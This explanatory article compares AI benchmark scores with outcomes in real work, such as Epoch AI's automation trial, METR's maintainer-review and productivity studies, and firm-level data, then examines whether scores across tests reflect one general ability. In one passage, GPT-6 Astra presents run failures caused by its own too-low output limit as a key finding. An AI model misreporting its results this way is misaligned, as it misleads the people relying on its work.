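The choice of benchmarks can reverse the order of two leading models. Epoch AI calculates separate versions of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for mathematics and software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported an overall ECI of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. By late October, their overall values had risen to 169 and 166, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as new results arrive. Anyone comparing two ECI values should therefore take both from the same date,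 and anyone choosing a model for programming should use the software engineering version.

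## Comparing scores with results in real work

To learn whether a higher score means better work, researchers have to compare scores with outcomes outside the test, such as whether an employer would accept the model's work or how much software a company releases. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that higher-scoring models tend to be more useful in the field the test covers, but that the scores greatly overstate how much of the work a model can finish on its own.

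### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get the best AI agents of the time to do his job. They failed every task he gave them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) summarizes a larger trial that Epoch AI ran afterward. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

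The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. Epoch AI holds its staff to the same standards, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected this work or asked for revisions in every case if an employee had submitted it.

The models did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgment or infer a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1, for instance, received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch AI designer given the same task made a simple one. Open-weight models had trouble even with clearly defined tasks.

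In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for those two models and four others. None of the six met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

This is a small trial at one research organization, which both set the standard and judged the work. Leaving out a basic chart-making task also lowers the average somewhat. Epoch AI removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on that task and all 12 tasks counted equally, its average would have been about 68%.

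### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of a job

An average score doesn't show how many tasks a model finished. Suppose one model meets 65% of the criteria on each of 20 tasks, while another meets all the criteria on 13 tasks and none on the other seven. Both average 65%, but an employer could hand 13 of the tasks to the second model and none to the first.

The criteria a model misses may also be the hardest to meet. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments people could run. The unmet 35% of the rubric may therefore require much more than 35% of the effort.

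One mistake can invalidate all the work that depends on it. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The work could still earn rubric credit for clear writing and correct formatting, even though that conclusion is unusable.

Finding and fixing the mistakes takes time too. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours, and checking an AI's version takes three. If fixing it takes another five, the employee saves two hours, or 20%. If fixing it takes another eight, using the AI takes an hour longer than doing the task without it. The rubric score could be 65% in both cases.

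### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

For coding, METR (2026) compared SWE-bench Verified's automatic grading with the decisions of the people who maintain the software. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 tasks. Five models wrote the patches. The oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

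The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who wrote each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

METR used that 68% as the human baseline and divided each model's score by it, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge on 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than under automatic grading (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

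Some of the rejected patches worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the reported problem. The hidden tests aren't meant to measure style, but a patch that doesn't fix the bug should have failed them.

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon under automatic tests | Horizon under maintainer review |
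|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 came first on both measures, but GPT-5 dropped from second place to a tie for last. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. The time horizons are rough estimates, because SWE-bench's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond that range.

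The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their code after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. However, maintainers ignored the models' failure to write proper tests, which worked in the models' favor. Some maintainers may also have recognized the human patches, which were already part of their projects.

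It is unclear whether the gap between the automatic scores and the maintainers' acceptance rates was growing. The automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had led the benchmark at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### How much faster developers work

METR has also tested whether AI helps programmers finish their work sooner. In early 2025, it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The best models at the time could solve about 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

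The developers didn't notice the slowdown. On average, they thought AI was saving them about 20% of their working time, an overestimate of 40 percentage points.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

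Becker and colleagues think these figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

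A trial can miss a large time saving if developers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 80% of the time on three of them and none on the rest. AI would save 24% of the total time, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will show no saving.

Agents also made the time spent on tasks harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster.

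Surveys are easier to run but less reliable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that they worked three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but that saves little if the project didn't need one.

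METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the 2025 trial, although they may also do different kinds of work.

The most direct comparison of two models comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026). METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

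Everyone did the same task and had access to AI, so this design avoids the main problems of the second trial. The result also supports the benchmarks' ranking, since Fable 5 scores well above Opus 4.6 on both SWE-bench Verified and the Remote Labor Index. But the study was a pilot with one task, and a script's running time is as easy to measure as a benchmark score. Fable 5's advantage could be smaller in work with less obvious goals.

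### From more code to more software

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

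AI may not explain all of that increase, because the company also changed in other ways. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months for developers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer's output rises by 50% and the comparison group's rises by 10%, the increase linked to AI is about 36% (1.5/1.1 ≈ 1.36).

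The main estimate is that AI raised developers' output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and the rest of the gain came with further use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive developers use AI more. Two stricter methods gave smaller gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

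The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so it doesn't seem that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise. This suggests that developers were producing more working code, though it doesn't show how useful the code was.

The benefit also depended on the age of the repository. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This difference may help explain the slowdown in METR's early trial, where developers worked mostly on established projects.

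A study by He and colleagues found no clear sign that AI users pulled further ahead of their colleagues after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, as they should have if benchmark gains carried over directly. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last of these releases, so the study could easily have missed an effect. The company's records also don't show which model each developer used.

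Meanwhile, the company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

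MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. DeepTech深科技's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026), a Chinese news report that appears to cover the same study, gives a sample of 100,000 developers and the same 30% rise for software, but a 17-fold rise for code. The two coding figures probably measure different things, so the size of the gap between coding and releases depends on how coding activity is measured.

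Using records from 718 companies, Chen and Stratton (2026) similarly found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but that the gains didn't fully carry over to software output. They trace the shortfall for agents to code review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. If coding takes up a share f of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding s times as fast, then total output is multiplied by

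1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

An increase of 180% in coding speed means s is 2.8. If coding makes up 36% of the work (f), output rises by only 30%. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. The 36% is only an illustration, and companies can also change how they divide the work. But the formula shows that a large gain in coding and a small gain in releases can both be real.

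### What the tests leave out

These tests turn part of a working conversation into a finished request, which the model handles alone. OpenAI points out that the GitHub issues behind SWE-bench, for example, came from discussions between maintainers and contributors, often with a lot of back-and-forth.

Leaving feedback out of a benchmark can make a model look better or worse. A model that works alone can't ask what the client meant or correct a mistake that a reviewer points out, but it also never has to defend its choices or adapt when the client changes the request. METR's merge study illustrates both effects, because human reviewers rejected patches that had passed the tests, but the models couldn't respond to the reviews.

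Employees also know things that nobody writes into a task. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index leave out a company's general policies, processes and strategy. The benchmarks' designers also removed confidential and personal information, which may have simplified the data. Epoch AI's trial included more of this context, but the models still had trouble using it, as the cluttered chart shows. Simulated workdays, such as ORGWorld, also include some of this context, but the colleagues are scripted.

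A benchmark score doesn't include the cost of checking the work, because the benchmark's designers pay for the grading. An employer has to pay someone to check each result or accept the risk of not checking. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers could produce twice as many changes, but their coworkers couldn't give each one as much attention as before.

### Why real results can understate a model

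Disappointing results in real work may come from a poor scaffold, as Brand and Burnham suspected with APEX-Agents, rather than from a benchmark that overstates a model's ability. The patches in METR's merge study came from an older Epoch AI scaffold, which tended to produce lower scores than the developers reported. A better scaffold might have produced more acceptable code, although METR guesses that it would have raised the test scores by about as much.

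Companies also take time to learn how to use new tools. The company that He and colleagues chose was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit its developers' use of it, but still took ten months to approach its target. Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. He and colleagues compare this with the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only when companies also reorganized their work and trained their staff. Output in a given month may therefore reflect how well a company uses its models more than how capable they are.

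Sales, releases and downloads also depend on factors other than a model's ability. A company may not need more software, or customers may not have time for another app. If AI doubles the number of apps but total downloads stay the same, that is weak evidence about whether the apps work.

Slow adoption and weak demand can explain why so little extra software reaches the public, but not the results of Epoch AI's trial or METR's merge study, in which people judged the work itself. A poor scaffold or a lack of feedback could still explain some of the failures in those studies. Direct judgments of a model's work therefore deserve more weight in assessing what it can do, but forecasting its effect on a business also requires information about review, adoption and demand.

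### Which gaps have narrowed since 2025

The clearest change is in developers' speed. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and METR's later evidence suggests a speed-up of uncertain size, so the earlier result is out of date as evidence about current models.

The gap has also narrowed in freelance work. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% in November 2026. However, the Center for AI Safety had also given the agents stronger scaffolds between those dates. Progress on Epoch AI's own tasks has been smaller. Fable 5.1 could make a basic chart well enough for Epoch AI to start automating that step, but no model had met the standard on the remaining tasks by November.

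It is harder to tell whether models now write code that maintainers would accept. METR found that the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, but the newest model in its study was Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. FrontierCode 2.0 covers newer models, but its scores can't be compared directly with METR's results because its tasks are different. Repeating METR's study with current models would show whether the gap has closed.

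Code review has probably fallen further behind code writing. Reviews at the company that He and colleagues studied had become much less thorough by April 2026, and Chen and Stratton found longer review times across hundreds of firms. A better coding model could widen the gap by producing more code for people to check, unless its code also needs less checking or companies can rely on AI reviewers. The share of changes that are later reversed has stayed steady, which is encouraging for AI review, but this measure would miss code that works now and is expensive to maintain later.

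## Testing whether scores on different tests share one cause

A coding score can match results in real projects without indicating other abilities. To find out whether it does indicate them, researchers compare many models' scores on many tests. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and this pattern is stronger among AI models than among people. The cause is harder to establish because each new generation of models improves at almost everything, which would make scores rise together whether the models have one underlying ability or many separate ones.

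### From a score table to a general factor

Suppose five models take three tests:

| Model | Coding | Office work | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 25 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 30 | 80 |
| Average | 50 | 20 | 60 |

A correlation measures how closely the scores on two tests rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (high scores on one go with low scores on the other) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). For coding and office work, we can measure each model's distance from the average in steps of 10 points for coding and 5 for office work. From A to E, the distances are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for coding and −1, 0, −2, 1 and 2 for office work. Multiplying each model's two numbers and adding the results gives 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 7. The total would be 10 if the two sets of numbers matched exactly, so the correlation is 7/10,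 or 0.7. The other two pairs of tests have the same correlation.

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first component. Here the three tests get equal weights, because all the correlations are equal. Adding up the steps gives −3 for A, B and C, 3 for D and 6 for E. When k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

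share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If every pair of three tests has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component accounts for 80% of the variance in standardized scores. The remaining 20% can still matter. Models A, B and C have identical totals, but A is best at science, B at office work and C at coding.

A first component that explains a high share of the variation is weaker evidence of a shared cause when there are few tests. With three unrelated tests, it would still explain a third of the variation, and chance can raise that share a lot if there are only a few models. Researchers therefore often run a parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random data of the same size and keeps only the components that explain more variation than their random counterparts.

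Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. In the example, a single factor with a strength (called a loading) of 0.84 on every test reproduces all the correlations, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. This general factor accounts for 70% of the variation in the data, while the first component accounts for 80%. Percentages from studies that use different methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

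### The evidence for one dominant dimension

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks that had at least five models in common. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, such as coding and mathematics. Squaring these figures gives roughly the share of variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, about 62% and 46%. Coding scores are therefore informative about mathematics scores, though less so than about other coding scores.

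Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to scores on many benchmarks. The first component explains about half the variation, and every benchmark that contributes much to it has a positive weight. Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores with estimates from the five most similar models, which may make the pattern look more regular than it is.

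The largest early study, Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, covered 591 models. It used scores on 12 tests, taken from Hugging Face in March 2024, and excluded models that were nearly copies of one another. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

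The comparison with people probably exaggerates how general the models were. Nine of the 12 tests used questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none involved coding, office work or spatial reasoning. Three of the knowledge tests had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they added little new information. But the lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, so a shared subject doesn't guarantee similar results. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the similar tests may have inflated the factor, and they avoid calling it artificial general intelligence.

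Later studies with other tests also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounts for almost 70%, although two other factors also exceed the level expected from random data.

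### Where coding and office work fall

Coding tests fit Epoch AI's first component well, but office and computer-use tests are most prominent in the second. The table shows some of the largest weights in each component.

| First component | Weight | Second component | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 0.30 | The Agent Company (office work) | 0.42 |
| Aider polyglot (coding) | 0.29 | OSUniverse (computer use) | 0.37 |
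| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 0.28 | OSWorld (computer use) | 0.35 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (mathematics) | 0.25 | VideoMME (questions about videos) | −0.35 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 0.23 | FrontierMath Tier 4 (harder mathematics) | −0.26 |

A model ranks high on the second component if it does better on agent tasks than its overall level would predict, and worse on video and very hard mathematics. The top five models were versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness." The component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

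A later analysis supports part of this pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general Epoch Capabilities Index with its indices for software engineering and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates the field indices by keeping each test's estimated difficulty fixed and re-estimating the models' abilities from scores in that field alone. In most generations, Claude models have scored above their general index in software engineering. Their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both came within one point of their general index.

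Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether work-related benchmarks form a group of their own. The study used July 2026 data from Artificial Analysis on 12 benchmarks. Zhu calls four of them economic benchmarks: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and two tests of customer-service and banking agents. The data included complete scores for 96 configurations of 89 models, as some models appeared at several effort settings.

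The economic benchmarks didn't form a separate group. They correlated almost as strongly with academic tests as with one another, and the parallel analysis supported only one factor. Zhu had fixed the decision rule before collecting the data, so it's harder to attribute the result to choosing a convenient method afterward.

Zhu also tried to predict each economic score from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variation, and using three separate factors instead raised this to 81%. The small improvement suggests that the average leaves out some useful information, but two methods based on decision trees predicted better from the average than from the three factors. The 77% is a generous estimate of how well academic tests predict work scores, because the 11 predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks.

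When Zhu nevertheless split the scores into three factors, after adjusting for release date, the coding tests fell under different factors. Terminal-Bench was most strongly linked to the same factor as GDPval, while SciCode, a test of scientific programming, was grouped with GPQA Diamond's science questions. One explanation is that long tasks with tools have more in common than tasks that merely involve code. But that doesn't explain why AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test, also belonged mainly with Terminal-Bench and GDPval.

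### Scores that rise together over time

Scores for two unrelated skills can be very highly correlated if both improve with every release. Suppose coding and legal work depend on separate skills, and four models come out each year. Each cell gives a model's coding score, then its legal score.

| Release year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10, 10 | 10, 20 | 20, 10 | 20, 20 |
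| 2025 | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 50, 40 | 50, 50 |
| 2026 | 70, 70 | 70, 80 | 80, 70 | 80, 80 |

Within each year, the correlation is zero. The two 2026 models with higher coding scores are no better at legal work, on average, than the two with lower scores, so coding scores would not help a law firm choose among them. Across all 12 models, however, the correlation is 0.96, and the first component accounts for 98% of the variation. A researcher who looked only at the combined data might conclude that a single ability explains both scores.

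Release date is closely related to overall scores in real data too. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between estimated capability and release date across 757 models. Epoch AI warns that this relationship inflates correlations for tests with a long history. METR's time horizons, for instance, go back to a model from 2019, and almost any test would rank that model below one from 2025. When tests include only recent models, there is more room for their rankings to differ.

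Researchers can reduce the problem by predicting each score from the release date and analyzing only the difference between the predicted and actual scores. This would remove the correlation entirely in the example, but much of it remains in real data. When Krakauer did this for 19 models on five tests, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between pairs of tests were still positive, averaging 0.71.

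In Zhu's data, the same adjustment reduced the first factor from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variation that the three factors shared. The 95% interval for this change is wide, from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu included only one configuration per model, the fall was 24 points.

Removing the release-date trend from scores can also remove some of the effect that researchers want to measure. If newer models have more of some general ability, their release dates partly reflect that ability. Zhu therefore doesn't treat the trend as mere noise.

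Adjusting for release date can also remove too little of the correlation between tests, because models from the same month differ in size. A developer may release a large model and a small one together, and the large one will usually do better on every test. Among the models that Ilić and Gignac studied, general ability had a correlation of 0.54 with model size, measured in parameters. According to Zhu, when Kearns adjusted a different set of scores for model size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Neither release date nor size appears to explain all of the correlation, but together they might explain more than either does alone.

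### Whether the general factor has weakened

If developers are specializing more, the first component should shrink over time. Krakauer looked for this decline in scores on MMLU, two mathematics tests and the HumanEval programming exercises.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
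| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline to new designs and to models that reason at length before answering, which improved some skills more than others. But the last period's figure of 64% comes from only four models, so it is compatible with a strong general factor or with none. When Krakauer shuffled the scores from the period with seven models to break any real relation between the tests, the first component still reached 64% or more about one time in 20. With four models, chance would produce such a share more often.

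The comparison between the two middle periods is better because Krakauer could confirm a first component in both. With a science test added, its share fell from 92% to 77%. However, each period included only seven models, and none of the analyses confirmed a second component.

HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, are an exception to the general pattern, with a correlation of only 0.04. This is weak evidence for Krakauer's suggestion that coding and advanced knowledge are nearly independent, because only nine models had scores on all six tests in that comparison. If the correlation comes from those nine, its 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.69. Many recent models also score near the maximum on HumanEval, which leaves little variation to compare.

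Krakauer's argument that models trade one skill for another, such as coding for knowledge, has a different weakness. The evidence is that seven of the ten correlations between the five tests were negative after subtracting the first component, with an average of −0.24. But subtracting a shared average makes some correlations negative automatically. In the first example, model A is two steps below average in coding, one below in office work and level in science. Subtracting its own average of −1 leaves −1, 0 and 1. The remainders always add up to zero, so a positive number on one test requires a negative one elsewhere.

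With five equally weighted tests, this arithmetic alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, almost exactly what Krakauer found, so the average is not evidence of a trade-off. The differences between pairs of tests may still be informative. The correlation was still 0.59 between the harder mathematics test and the science test, but −0.80 between the science test and the grade-school mathematics test.

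### Separating ability, size and test error

Some researchers try to model what causes the scores, not just how they correlate. Kearns assumes that a model's size affects its abilities, which in turn affect its scores, with some measurement error. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out size, so the largest factor can end up representing it. Methods that predict scores from size usually leave out measurement error, so they can treat quirks of particular tests as abilities. Kearns's statistical model, which includes both size and measurement error, removed the factor that resembled size and predicted scores on new tests more accurately than the size-based method did.

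Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied a similar idea to individual questions. They used more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. In their model, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × g + c × s − d)))

where g is general ability, s is an ability specific to that benchmark and d sets the difficulty. The values a and c determine how much the question depends on each ability. Suppose a and c are both 1. A model with g = 2 and s = 0 will then have the same chance as one with g = 1 and s = 1. The two get the same score on this benchmark, but the first should do better on others. Someone looking at the score alone can't tell them apart.

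General ability was strongly and consistently related to model size, but most abilities specific to a single benchmark were not, and some depended more on later training. Instruction-tuned models did much better on the instruction-following test than their general ability would predict, but there were signs that they did worse on a test of reasoning about long stories.

The adjustment changed the top of the ranking most. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by general ability, only one model from the original top 1% stayed there, though the overall order was similar (rank correlation 0.86). A high total score can therefore depend a good deal on narrower strengths or measurement error. The study doesn't show how large this effect is for coding agents or office work, because none of the six benchmarks tests either.

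The number of factors that researchers find also depends on which tests they use and how they decide which factors to keep. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in 29 models' results on 27 tasks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight, including long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning, in 60 models' results on 44 tasks. Maimon and colleagues kept any factor that accounts for more variation than a single average test, a rule that is often easier to satisfy than a comparison with random data. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

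### What changes when people take the tests

A single scale can't describe both people and AI models, even if the models' own scores share a strong general factor. Most people solve ARC-AGI's visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single number would put the same group ahead on both tests.

A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index includes human results and estimates four abilities, instead of one, for each model or group of people. Its labels for them are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The agentic group includes both SWE-bench Pro, which tests coding, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. Both are largely separate from the puzzles that define fluid intelligence.

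In the main results, the best models of August 2026 were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On agentic tasks they were roughly level with a skilled generalist, and on fluid intelligence they had probably passed the average person but not experts. How a model compares with people therefore depends heavily on which ability is tested, even though models that do better on one test tend to do better on others.

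These comparisons with people are fragile because only 6% of the possible scores were available. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities, so the developers assumed, for instance, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new versions of a model usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs gave quite different human levels on agentic tasks.

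### One ability, or many trained at once

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant dimension, "deep" and "contingent." In the deep case, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, so an improvement in coding would bring improvements everywhere. In the contingent case, the abilities are independent and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers have the money to train all of those abilities.

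Some AI systems have excelled at only one task, while others have done well on many. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person, but it was as narrow as the chess computer Deep Blue. Early language models learned to predict text from the web and then outperformed specialized systems on many language tasks.

The explanations can also each be partly true. Krakauer notes that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that test scores could correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose a coding test and an office test each depend equally on 100 independent skills and share 70 of them. Their scores would correlate at 0.7 without any single general ability. The shared skills might include reading long instructions, finding the right file and checking the result. Training on coding would then help only with the parts of office work that use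 those shared skills.

Claude models are consistently better at software than their overall level predicts, which is evidence against the purest version of the deep explanation, in which developers can change only one ability. Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence because the second component is small. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialized training tasks stronger evidence, because they would need fewer of them if every improvement carried over to everything else. But developers might also buy such tasks because training on them improves many other skills.

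To tell the explanations apart, Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't been trained on and checking whether the scores follow the general dimension. A high correlation would favor the deep explanation, and a low one the contingent explanation. The release-date example suggests that the models should also come from about the same time and be similar in size. Otherwise, a high correlation could just mean that newer or larger models do better.

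Choosing the test before seeing any results would also help. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so a collection of well-known "unusual" tests could make models look narrower than they are. Experiments that train a model on one kind of task and measure the effect on others would test for a shared cause even more directly, because the researcher controls what changes.

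The main obstacle is that outsiders don't know what developers include in training. A test that looks unusual to a person may resemble thousands of tasks the model was trained on, so a high score could reflect either general capability or that training.

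## Weighing the arguments for and against reading the gains as broad ability

Experiments that control a model's training and tasks the model is unlikely to have practiced can both help show how far a gain in coding or office work extends. People who disagree about this evidence often mean different things by broad ability. If it means doing many kinds of work, it doesn't matter whether developers trained the model on each kind separately, but this matters a great deal if it means coping with unfamiliar work.

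### Skills that other work also needs

One argument for broad ability is that coding and office tasks require many of the same skills as other jobs. To repair software or build a financial model, an agent has to plan, read carefully, reason and correct its own mistakes. A model that gets better at these skills through coding should therefore improve at other work.

According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the organizers of ARC Prize, a contest based on unfamiliar puzzles, similarly think that recent AI proofs in mathematics drew on the same abilities that their puzzle games require: finding a goal, planning, memory and exploration.

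Coding can also help directly, because an agent can write programs to solve problems unrelated to software. ARC-AGI-2, one of the contest's tests, consists of visual puzzles. Each has a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents separately write and test programs for the rule. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system runs on an open model and scored 87% on the public leaderboard. The best score in the previous year's contest was 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), but that was on a private set of puzzles.

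OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did something similar in a maze game with guards. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote a program to find its way, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

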